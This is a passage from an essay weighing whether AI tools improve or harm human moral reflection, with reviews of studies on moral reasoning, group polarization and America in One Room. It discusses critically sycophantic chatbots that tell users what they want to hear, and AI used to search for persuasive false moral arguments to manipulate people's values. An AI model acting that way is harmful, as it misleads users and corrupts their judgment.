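5. The tools will probably be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them and think about how far to trust them.
6. Philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to how much progress it can bring.

Clay and Ontiveros conclude that philosophers should put significant effort into developing AI tools now and use them as soon as they are available. The duty falls on the profession as a whole, so not every philosopher has to take it up. It applies only when a person should be doing philosophy rather than, say, taking their partner to the hospital. They argue that philosophical progress is valuable enough to create this duty because truer philosophy eventually reaches other sciences, newspapers and policymakers.

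The forecast in their argument, which they revised in 2023, has held up well. Language models already find and summarise literature, play the part of a given philosopher, and put many ordinary arguments into logical notation, although they make mistakes. It also seems reasonable that philosophers should help check them. It is much more doubtful that better tools will lead to truer views.

### From better tools to truer views

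Clay and Ontiveros argue that someone who gets better at finding errors and justifications will hold truer views, and they defend this largely by explaining what the words mean. Relevant literature is mostly literature that helps a researcher find or argue for the truth, an error is mostly something that leads to falsehood, and an argument justifies its conclusion by making it more likely to be true. Given those meanings, the claim is almost trivial. It is much harder to show that AI would make philosophers better at these tasks. A tool can easily help people find arguments they consider good, but people disagree about whether those arguments make their conclusions more likely to be true.

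Suppose Nadia rejects the Repugnant Conclusion and Tom accepts it. A good argument-mapping tool could help Nadia find a dozen respectable ways to reject Parfit's argument, and help Tom find as many explanations of why her intuition is unreliable. Both would understand the problem better, but if the question has a correct answer, one of them would also have become better at defending a wrong view.

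The definition of progress makes the conclusion easier to reach. It counts intermediate stages on the way to true views, such as finding literature and producing arguments, so philosophy could progress by this definition without anyone's views becoming truer. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to become truly more capable with its help. A philosopher with excellent software might therefore write better papers without becoming better at judging which of them is right.

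The step is more plausible for tools that find errors than for tools that produce arguments. A program that detects ambiguous terms and false statistics weakens bad arguments on every side. If mistaken views rely on such arguments more often than correct ones, the overall effect favours the truth. That is a fair assumption when a dispute depends on facts, such as how much chickens suffer on ordinary farms. The assumption is less helpful in population ethics, where most well-known arguments are valid and people disagree about the premises.

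Clay and Ontiveros also hope that AI will help philosophers communicate, and so lead them to agree for the right reasons. They argue that agreement among equally able, largely unbiased people who can exchange arguments freely is evidence that they have found the truth. Habermas hoped for something similar. But if everyone relies on the same software, its errors could affect all of them, and their agreement would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that Condorcet's theorem fails when voters' mistakes are linked.

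To guard against bad inputs, Clay and Ontiveros suggest that philosophers review each other's sets of premises, as they now do with journal articles. Reviewers would reject sets that are too far from sound. This would catch careless work, but Nadia and Tom would presumably reject different sets.

### Scale

Even if AI were never better than a good philosophy tutor, it could make that kind of tutoring available to everyone. Giving each of Canada's more than 30 million adults an hour a week with a human tutor would take over a million tutors, each teaching 30 hours a week.

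Lara compares his assistant with a human teacher who uses the same Socratic method and databases. The machine is available at any hour, doesn't get tired and can work in many languages. He expects its price to fall, as the price of mobile phones did, and suggests that governments could subsidise it. It might also suit people who are too shy or short-tempered to learn from a human teacher. In 2021 he thought human teachers were much quicker in conversation, but language models have since removed most of that advantage.

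He acknowledges that having one's beliefs questioned is often unpleasant, and that only people who see some value in examining their lives will want to take part. A Socratic chatbot available to everyone could therefore end up mostly helping people who are already reflective. It also has to compete with chatbots that agree with their users, which many people will prefer. Researchers have begun to test whether people who do use a Socratic chatbot reason better.

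### Speed

Clay and Ontiveros open their paper with Derek Parfit's 2011 remark that the world was changing faster than ever and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform themselves and their successors. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whom Lara and Deckers cite, had a related worry that human morality evolved for a radically different kind of society and can't cope with the dangers of the present one. They wanted to respond by changing people's biology, but Lara and Deckers think using AI would be safer.

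If AI speeds up technical change, moral thinking falls further behind. In Britain, 46 years passed between the founding of the main society against the slave trade in 1787 and the law that abolished slavery in most of the colonies. If technology developed ten times as fast, the same amount of technical change would take less than five years. A society that still needed 46 years to recognise a serious wrong might by then have built its economy around it. On this argument, people need AI to speed up their moral thinking so that it keeps pace with technology.

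The argument is strongest for the parts of moral thinking that AI can speed up, such as finding out whom a new technology affects and what others have argued about it. People would still need time to read the arguments, talk to each other and get used to an unfamiliar idea. The more the argument relies on speed, the more it supports letting AI reflect for people, which is a different proposal from helping them reflect. It also doesn't show that faster moral thinking is the only way to keep up with technology. People could slow the technology down, or postpone the decisions that would be hardest to reverse, as supporters of the long reflection recommend.

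### A chatbot that disagrees

The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a system for Americans deciding how to vote on ballot measures. Chenhao Tan leads the project, which includes researchers at the Australian National University. His team thought ordinary chatbots accept the user's framing of a question and settle too quickly on a tidy answer, so they designed CivicChats to challenge people.

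Users can choose between three kinds of conversation. In the first, they get a neutral explanation of what a measure would do and the main considerations. In the second, they read strong arguments against their position. In the third, they answer questions about the values behind their reaction, what their position depends on and what would change their mind, much as they would with the Socratic assistant. They can record their position as yes, no or undecided, and update it as they go.

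The team also built CivicEval, which scores the conversations against written criteria. They cover whether the chatbot is even-handed, challenges users appropriately and avoids sycophancy. A chatbot could behave well by all these criteria without improving anyone's reasoning. The team has therefore begun a preregistered study that compares the three kinds of conversation with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot. According to the University of Chicago, the study will assess how well voters understand the measures and their trade-offs, how confident they are in their decisions, and how well they justify them. The team has not yet reported results.

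Understanding and justification are sensible things to measure. Confidence is harder to interpret, because a voter who discovers a serious objection should probably become less confident. None of these measures can show whether people moved towards the better side of a moral question, and an even-handed research team could hardly decide which side that was.

### What the case assumes

In the toy model of persuasion, stronger arguments on both sides left the long-run share of people who are right at 60%. AI help could even lower that share. Suppose the share of mistaken people who switch sides in each round rises from 6% to 9%, but the share of correct people who switch doubles from 4% to 8%. The long-run share who are right then falls to 53%, even though mistaken people are now more likely to switch to the right view.

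The supporters' case assumes that AI help makes good arguments more persuasive to a greater degree than it does bad ones. A chatbot that always argues against its user does not do this by itself, because it argues just as hard against people who are right as against people who are wrong. It helps only if users can tell a strong objection from one that merely sounds strong. The Socratic assistant relies on the same ability and is designed to develop it through practice. The artificial moral advisor relies on it less, because experts have built some moral limits into the software, but those limits guide users towards the truth only if the experts are right.

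A good test of an AI system for moral reflection would use bad arguments as well as good ones. Almost any persuasive tool could get people to accept a sound argument they had previously rejected. It would be more impressive if, after using the tool for a month, people also became harder to convince with a clever argument for a false conclusion.

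## The case that AI would make moral reflection worse

Critics argue that relying on AI could make people worse at judging moral arguments, and that some people will use AI to exploit weaknesses in others' judgment. They also ask who would control the systems, and whether a community should let a machine settle its moral questions at all.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people become good at moral judgment through repeated practice in the right conditions. Even someone with a clear rule, such as "treat people fairly", has to notice what matters in each case. Green defines moral deskilling in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He expects it to happen as people delegate decisions to AI, unless they work to prevent it.

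In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai apply this argument to artificial moral advisors. They cite a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Losing some skill at map reading may be a fair trade, since it is only useful for getting somewhere. But Landes and colleagues think moral skill is valuable in itself, so getting better at something else wouldn't make up for losing it. Lara and Deckers complained that Ines, the cook choosing between chicken and beef, would choose no better than before if her advisor stopped working, but if the deskilling argument is right, she would choose worse.

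There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most work on it is conceptual. Machines can also improve people's skills. Landes and colleagues note that professional Go players played better after seeing how AI programs play. But Go players find out whether they won, while Ines gets no such feedback on her moral choices.

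Landes and colleagues therefore recommend a Socratic assistant. They distinguish telling from showing. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she will believe him if she trusts him. Or he can point at the window, and she will see the rain for herself. They use "authority machines" for systems that tell and "inspiration machines" for systems that show.

Asking users questions doesn't guarantee that they will think for themselves. Many diners would hear "Are you sure you want the steak instead of the vegan pizza?" as an instruction. Landes and colleagues accept that the effect depends on how users treat the output. Users must take the assistant seriously enough to think about what it says, but not so seriously that they obey it. That balance is hard to achieve because people mostly expect software to make choices easier.

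### Right answers without understanding

Suppose that an advisor correctly tells a hospital administrator that it would be wrong to pass over Rosa, who is close to death, for a slightly better match. The administrator now has a true belief, but Hills argues in *Moral Testimony* (2013) that she may still lack moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. She must be able to follow someone else's explanation of why it would be wrong, explain it in her own words, infer the verdict from the reason, and infer the reason from the verdict. She must also be able to make both inferences in similar cases, such as one about livers.

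One reason to want these abilities is that the next case will be different. Another is Hills's view that an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who gives correct change because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right, so on her view his action has no moral worth.

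The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks that this makes the ordinary and sensible habit of asking others for moral advice look suspicious. Her *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) gives the example of a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They would save money if the answer were yes, which could bias them, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. People also differ in moral skill, much as doctors differ in how well they read X-rays. A man who opposes sexism but often fails to notice it may do better to trust his female friends about what is sexist, and he may learn to notice it himself by doing so.

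Hills concedes part of this. She says that some people who lack full moral understanding do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, just as some people who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to imitate those who can. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if relying on moral testimony is less than ideal, it doesn't follow that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who deliberate together sometimes have to defer to each other on moral matters, and that those who trust themselves too much can derail the discussion.

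Hills's argument is also mainly about testimony without reasons, but a language model can explain why passing over Rosa would be wrong and then answer questions about livers. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential, and a patient chatbot might provide something like cooperative testimony.

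These replies work best when people have good reason to think the advisor is reliable. Sliwa argues that taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong seems odd because the question is so controversial that nobody can expect to find a reliable source on it. The same is true of the Repugnant Conclusion, and probably of whether quality of life should count in allocating kidneys. Her defence of moral testimony therefore gives little support to deferring to AI on the questions that divide people most.

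### Hearing what one wants to hear

The arguments about deskilling and deference assume that people will follow an AI advisor's recommendations, but Liu and colleagues, who include Vallor, think many won't. An advisor gives people no motive to act, so someone may agree that lentils are the best choice and serve beef anyway. Deciding whether to accept moral advice is also a moral judgment, subject to the same biases the advisor is supposed to correct. They cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it agreed with their moral and political views. An advisor that learned from the advice its users accepted could end up confirming what they already believed.

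Liu and colleagues compare someone who asks an AI for moral advice to a young man in an example of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who is torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he has picked an advisor whose answer he can roughly predict, so he has already partly decided. They also argue that a person can recognise good moral advice only if she already knows what good advice is, in which case she hardly needs it.

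That last argument is too strong, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, as students do when someone explains why they must turn over the card with the 7. Some of the other objections apply mainly to an advisor that relies on values the user entered at the start, as in Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal. A language model could instead check whether Ines still gives animals the same weight.

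Liu and colleagues see a better case for a narrower advisor that helps doctors with ethical dilemmas. Clinical ethicists could help design it, and doctors already share four principles: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. But they warn that Watson, a system for recommending cancer treatments that IBM shelved in 2020, aimed only at maximising disease-free survival and couldn't take account of what individual patients valued.

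Selective acceptance remains a problem. It also affects advice from friends, but a company may lose a customer when its advice is unwelcome, so it has a stronger incentive than most friends to tell people what they want to hear.

### Corrupting people's values

Wei Dai worries that AI could damage the values that people use to judge advice. A program that labels pictures can do well on pictures like those it learned from and badly on others, and an attacker can make it mislabel a photograph by altering the image slightly. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar weaknesses. He suspects that they make sense only in a small range of situations and give more or less random answers outside it.

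An AI that sincerely tried to help people could still take them outside that range. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer pleasures they couldn't resist. If they asked it for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai claims that even AI that does what its users intend could speed up progress in a bad direction, compared with a world without AI. He doesn't claim that such AI would be worse than AI systems with aims of their own.

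People might also use AI to deliberately change someone else's values. Dai thinks this is easier to do than to defend against, because an attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has no clear test for telling manipulation from useful discussion. Suppose, for illustration, that one false argument in 10,000 would convince a careful reader. She would rarely come across one by chance, but a system that drafted a million false arguments and tested them on simulated readers could find about a hundred convincing ones.

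People who are uncertain about morals would be easier to manipulate than people who are sure of themselves. An uncertain person could protect herself by refusing to listen to anyone, but then she would stop learning. A fanatic who thinks he has nothing left to learn can block all outside messages and lose nothing by his own standards.

People do have some defences. One reader, commenting on Dai's argument, described instinct as a check on reflection. If someone's grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong should make him doubt the theory. Dai agrees that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that this often protects people from human manipulators. But he cites Nazism and cults as cases where it failed, and expects it to fail more often against AI. Gut feelings can also preserve moral mistakes. Many people once felt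 disgust at interracial marriage, and they would not have changed their minds if they had always trusted that feeling.

Each person could also use an AI to check the arguments she meets. It could catch false statistics and plain contradictions, but to do much more it would need a standard for good moral arguments, and people don't agree on one.

Dai's analogy with image classifiers is probably too pessimistic. A classifier can fail because of a change too small for a person to notice, while human reasoning has coped with conditions very unlike those in which it evolved. But even without the analogy, the attacker has an advantage if it is easier to find out whether an argument persuades people than whether it is sound.

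### Control and shared errors

A developer can also influence people's values without trying to manipulate anyone. Liu and colleagues expect that only governments and large companies could afford to build a general moral advisor, and they note that any moral limits the developer sets will favour some principles over others. They also fear that a government could use the system to keep people's moral judgments close to an approved profile.

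Even a well-meaning developer influences users' moral reasoning, because training affects which considerations the system raises first. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that language models repeatedly explain and justify choices to their users, who often see them as having no motives or agenda. People who know a newspaper's politics can allow for that when they read it, but they may not think to do the same with a chatbot.

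If millions of people use the same system, they will share its mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, as in Condorcet's theorem. The table compares the results when they decide independently with the results when they follow AI systems that are right 90% of the time. With several systems, people split into roughly equal groups, and the systems' errors are independent.

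| How people decide | Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 98% |
| All follow one system | 90% | 90% |
| Each follows one of three systems | 90% | 97% |
| Each follows one of five systems | 90% | 99% |

When everyone follows one AI system, each person is much more likely to be right than if people judged for themselves, but the majority is less likely to be right. Several competing systems can solve this problem if their errors are independent, which is doubtful because developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Liu and colleagues also worry that competition for users would encourage the kind of exploitation found on social media.

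Critics can't examine millions of private conversations with AI the way they can all read the same front page. This makes AI's influence on moral reasoning harder to scrutinize than a newspaper's, though such influence is not new. Newspapers, schools and churches have always chosen which moral considerations people hear about, and a few broadcasters once reached most of the public in many countries.

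Publishing the instructions that a developer gives its models would help. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents about how their models should behave, so outsiders can object to particular rules. But these documents set out what the developer intends, which may differ from what the model does. To find out whether an assistant neglects waiting time when it discusses kidney allocation, researchers would have to ask it the same question many times in different ways and count how often it raised each consideration.

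### Who should settle moral questions

Even if developers overcame all these problems and built a system that gave better moral answers than any group of people, a community might still have a claim to settle its moral questions itself. In a 2023 argument that Landes and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Iskra Fileva holds that people have a duty, not just a right, to use their own moral reasoning. On her view, the members of a community govern its moral life together, and someone who merely defers is free-riding on the others' work. She also thinks people are more likely to find the moral truth together than by deferring to an authority, partly because an authority that nobody questions can lead everyone astray.

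The duty to reason also matters to the people who live with the result. A patient who loses her place in the queue because of a rule can ask the people who made it to justify it. If they adopted the rule only because a machine recommended it, they may be unable to answer her, even if it is a good rule.

But a community's claim to reach its own conclusions has limits, and Fileva allows some exceptions to her rule against deference. In the 1780s, enslaved people's claim to be free was far stronger than the British public's claim to work out for itself whether slavery was wrong. If a reliable advisor could have brought abolition forward by a generation, ignoring it so that the public could reach its own conclusion would be hard to defend.

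Fileva's argument is a better reason to leave the final decision with people than to keep a machine's advice from them, because people who hear the advice and argue about it are still using their own judgment. Their claim to decide is strongest when they will bear the consequences. The Canadians who advised on kidneys had a fairly weak claim by that standard, since none of them had kidney disease, although any of them might one day need a transplant.

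## How well people reason about morals, alone and in groups

The hopes and fears about AI assistance both depend on four factual questions: how well people reason about morals without it, how it affects group discussion, how it changes people's moral views, and whether it can judge moral arguments itself. The first question matters to both sides because if people already reason well, AI can add little and could do a lot of harm, but if they reason badly, even a mediocre assistant might help.

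### Order and wording

Even professional philosophers, with their training and practice, may not make reliable moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same moral cases in different orders. The order changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Everyone read two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a sidetrack where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop,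 in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. All participants rated each act they read about from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

The average verdict on Switch moved from slightly good (3.2) when people read it first to slightly bad (4.2) when they had just read Push or Drop. Order also changed how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating, from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Among the 99 ethics specialists in this analysis, the share who gave their two cases the same rating rose from 26% to 56%. That is a larger shift than other philosophers showed, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

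Wording mattered even more. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. They can either save 200 for certain or take a gamble that has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Across this case and a similar one, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die. When the same options were described by how many would be saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of non-philosophers did.

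Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. The typical participant in this group still spent only 98 seconds on the first trolley case, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of a week of thought.

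David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive and could explain the wording effect without faulty reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who know this example should be less likely to misread it, yet those people showed the same effect. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* on Daily Nous, later research has confirmed that presentation order influences philosophers' judgments.

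The evidence about general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who had judged the earlier cases in one order thought it worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had judged them in another order. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Philosophers' principles may therefore be steadier than their judgments about cases. That would be a problem for Nadia, who rejects total utilitarianism because it conflicts with her judgment about a case.

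Coherence is one of the four things "improve" can mean, and these studies measure it, or at least one condition for it. If a person's verdict on Switch depends on what she just read, she has no settled judgment for her principles to fit. The studies can't show which verdict is true.

### Whether ethical argument changes what people do

Philosophers don't seem to behave better than other people either. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational* cites studies of voting, returning library books and common courtesy in which philosophers often did no better than anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of those outside philosophy.

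Students may be more persuadable. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article on its topic, discussed the topic for 50 minutes, and could watch a related video. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charitable giving.

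Schwitzgebel and his co-authors also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. This evidence is unusually good because it doesn't depend on students' own reports. In a later study, the same researchers showed a film with factory-farm footage to half of the students. A few days later, those who had seen it were no more likely than the rest to call factory-farmed meat unethical, which suggests that the article and discussion changed opinions without the film.

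Arguments can also increase donations, though finding one that works takes some effort. Schwitzgebel and Cushman held a contest for the written argument that would persuade research participants to give the most to charity out of a possible $10 bonus. People who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, gave about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for people who read an unrelated text. Lindauer and Singer explain that $25 can prevent a person in a poor country from going blind. They then ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight, and argue that another child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of the reader's child.

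That argument combines a fact about prices, an upsetting picture and an appeal to consistency, so the contest can't show which of them moved people. The contest and the restaurant receipts also measured conduct, which none of the four meanings covers. The meat questionnaire did measure moral belief, but the students' beliefs became truer only if the argument against factory farming is sound. Many philosophers think it is, but someone who disagrees could read the same results as evidence that a university course can lead people to give up a correct view.

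### Two minutes to agree

Small groups can often agree on a moral rating, even on divisive subjects. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with the audiences of two events, with complete answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The Argentine audience heard four cases, including an abortion in the 20th week of pregnancy and parents who smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the family. Each person rated the act from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and reported how certain they were. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a shared rating. Judging by the number of follow-up answers in the paper, they did so in nearly three quarters of the debates.

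Navajas and colleagues found a slight tendency for groups with ratings like 0, 5 and 10 to agree more easily than groups with ratings like 0, 9 and 10, in which two members already think nearly the same. This is the opposite of what we would expect if groups reached agreement by giving in to the majority. Groups were also more likely to agree if the middle person was confident and the people at the extremes were not. Navajas and colleagues call such middle members "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. Almost a third of the people who chose 5 were highly certain of it, so a moderate rating isn't always a sign of indecision.

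Some of this movement would have happened without any conversation, because people who answer a question twice don't always give the same answer. To see how much, the researchers had 98 students rate the cases twice with an unrelated quiz in between. Among people with extreme opinions, 12.8% of those who took the quiz changed their rating, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked in groups.

Talking made the group's average rating more extreme in 41.1% of debates and more moderate in 42.5%, though the moderating shifts were larger (1.49 points against 1.11). A mediator can make a group more extreme. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3, but the middle member's rating is 9, so moving toward that member's view makes the group's average more extreme. Participants also became slightly more certain of their views, even in groups that failed to agree, whereas the equal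 weight view recommends becoming less certain after discovering that two strangers disagree.

The experiment measures whether people can find a verdict they all accept, which is the fourth meaning of "improve". Nobody had to say what would justify a 5 for the abortion, and three people could accept that number for three different reasons or because time was running out. Still, people may underestimate how often such conversations succeed. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), pairs who discussed moral issues face to face agreed more often than people expected when they only imagined the conversation.

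### Whether groups become more utilitarian

A group's verdict can also differ from what its members privately think. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), people judged moral dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. In each dilemma, someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number of people, as in Push. The groups were more willing to accept this than their members had been alone. But when the members judged alone again, they were less utilitarian than the verdict they had agreed to.

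So the discussion doesn't seem to have convinced them. The paper's highlights, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), attribute the shift to conformity and report that groups found the dilemmas less stressful than individuals did. People may find it easier to approve of a death when they share responsibility for it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) attributes the effect in human groups to greater sensitivity to outcomes.

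The shift towards utilitarian verdicts in groups may not be real. *Compromising on Moral Issues* describes two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then together, then alone again. The studies found evidence against a general utilitarian shift. Groups instead moved further towards whatever most of their members already thought, and this time the members' later private judgments did change. The results may differ from the earlier ones because the dilemmas were different, or because people answered different questions about them. If groups mostly strengthen the majority view, they will look utilitarian whenever most of their members already lean that way.

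Thinking about reasons by oneself may have a different effect. In one study, people who thought about the reasons for their choices paid more attention to moral rules but no more attention to consequences (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*).

A shift towards utilitarian verdicts would make people's moral beliefs truer only if utilitarianism is right about these cases. Keshmirian and colleagues directly measured acceptance, which can be a poor guide to what people believe, since people in their study agreed to a verdict and privately rejected it minutes later. The change in private judgments in *Compromising on Moral Issues* is closer to a change of belief, but people could have changed their judgments because they heard good reasons or because they learned they were outnumbered.

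### Group polarization

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who lean the same way often hold more extreme views after talking to each other. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) summarises the two main causes he gives. Group members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they compare themselves with each other and adjust their opinions to fit in.

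The first cause can affect even people who weigh every argument fairly. Suppose six people favour giving donated kidneys to whoever has waited longest. Each knows four arguments for this rule and one against it, and no two know any of the same ones. After they share their arguments, each knows 24 for the rule and six against. If they count all arguments equally, each person's balance in favour grows from three arguments to 18. If three of the six had started on the other side, with four arguments against the rule and one for it, everyone would have ended up with 15 arguments on each side.

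In 2005, Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade had about 60 people in Colorado discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers afterwards. Opinions within each group also became more alike. By the fourth meaning of "improve", each group did better, but the participants as a whole did worse because the liberals and conservatives moved further apart.

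In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Arvan blames some of this polarization on the common view that people discover moral truths by intuition or argument. He thinks people would polarize less if they saw morality as something they create by negotiating compromises. This view might well calm a debate about kidney allocation, but a person who held it in 1780 would have had less reason to say that a negotiated compromise over slavery was wrong.

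### America in One Room

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford who developed the deliberative poll, thinks good design can prevent group polarization. He and his colleagues tested this in America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought registered voters from across the United States to Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Of the 526 who came, 523 completed the event. Another 844 people filled in the same questionnaires but received no briefing and didn't join the discussions.

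The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13 that mixed supporters of both parties. Moderators made sure each group covered the arguments on both sides, and nobody had to reach agreement or vote in front of others. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in confidential questionnaires before and after the weekend. This design worked against both of the causes Sunstein identified.

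Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On these, most Republicans who took a position were on one side and most Democrats on the other, and at least 15% of each party chose the extreme rating for its side. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these movements as statistically significant, including one on a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group hardly changed its views, and when the researchers compared the participants' movements with the control group's, 20 of the 26 were significant.

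The table shows the average ratings for five of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Let people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children stay | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
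| A Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

On the first four proposals, the gap between the parties shrank because both moved in the same direction and one moved further. Republicans moved more on immigration, and Democrats moved more on the minimum wage and the bonds. On the Green New Deal, the parties ended up slightly further apart. Deliberation also does not seem to bring people closer on every issue, since the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

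Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* says that views on all 26 proposals became significantly less polarized. In the original paper, this is true of people who started at either end of the scale (0 or 10), but not of party members in general. People at the ends could only move inwards, so they would probably have done so a little anyway, but they still moved significantly more than the control group. Participants also came to like the opposing party more. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 out of 100, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

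These results mostly concern the fourth meaning of "improve", because the parties can accept a policy more easily when they disagree less about it. They also concern understanding, since the participants learned relevant facts and heard the other side's reasons. Whether the participants moved towards the right policies is a separate question, which people will answer according to their own politics.

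### Facts, empathy and moral reasons

To learn whether moral reasoning caused these shifts, we would need to separate its effects from those of the other things that happened during the weekend. Facts clearly played a part. Democrats who turned against the economic proposals talked about the national debt and about how a single minimum wage would affect places with very different living costs. They may have cared just as much about poor workers as before, but changed their minds about how to help them.

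Facts alone probably weren't enough, though. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier deliberative polls that gave some people only the information found little or no change in their opinions. That comparison is weaker evidence about moral reasoning than it may seem, because discussion may also change opinions by getting people to take in the facts. A person who skims a booklet at home may study it carefully if she has to discuss it with 12 strangers.

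Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, emphasised empathy, telling Stanford News (2021) that people began to see each other as human beings. According to the article, attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect others personally. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and their stories came up in the discussions of immigration. A listener learns something from such a story about what deportation does to a family. She may also give that family's interests more weight, or she may just feel bad about disagreeing with the person telling it, which is the only one of these that is clearly a poor reason to change her mind.

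The questionnaires can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by asking people about their factual beliefs and their values before and after deliberation. If a Republican came to support letting people who arrived as children stay, and her beliefs about their numbers and their effect on wages hadn't changed, moral reasons or sympathy would be the more likely cause. Showing some groups the personal stories and other groups the same facts in plain text would help distinguish moral reasons from sympathy. The organisers have recordings of the discussions and have begun to analyse the reasoning in the transcripts.

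Most of the shift in participants' policy views didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views had nearly disappeared. Participants still voted differently from the control group in the 2020 election, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

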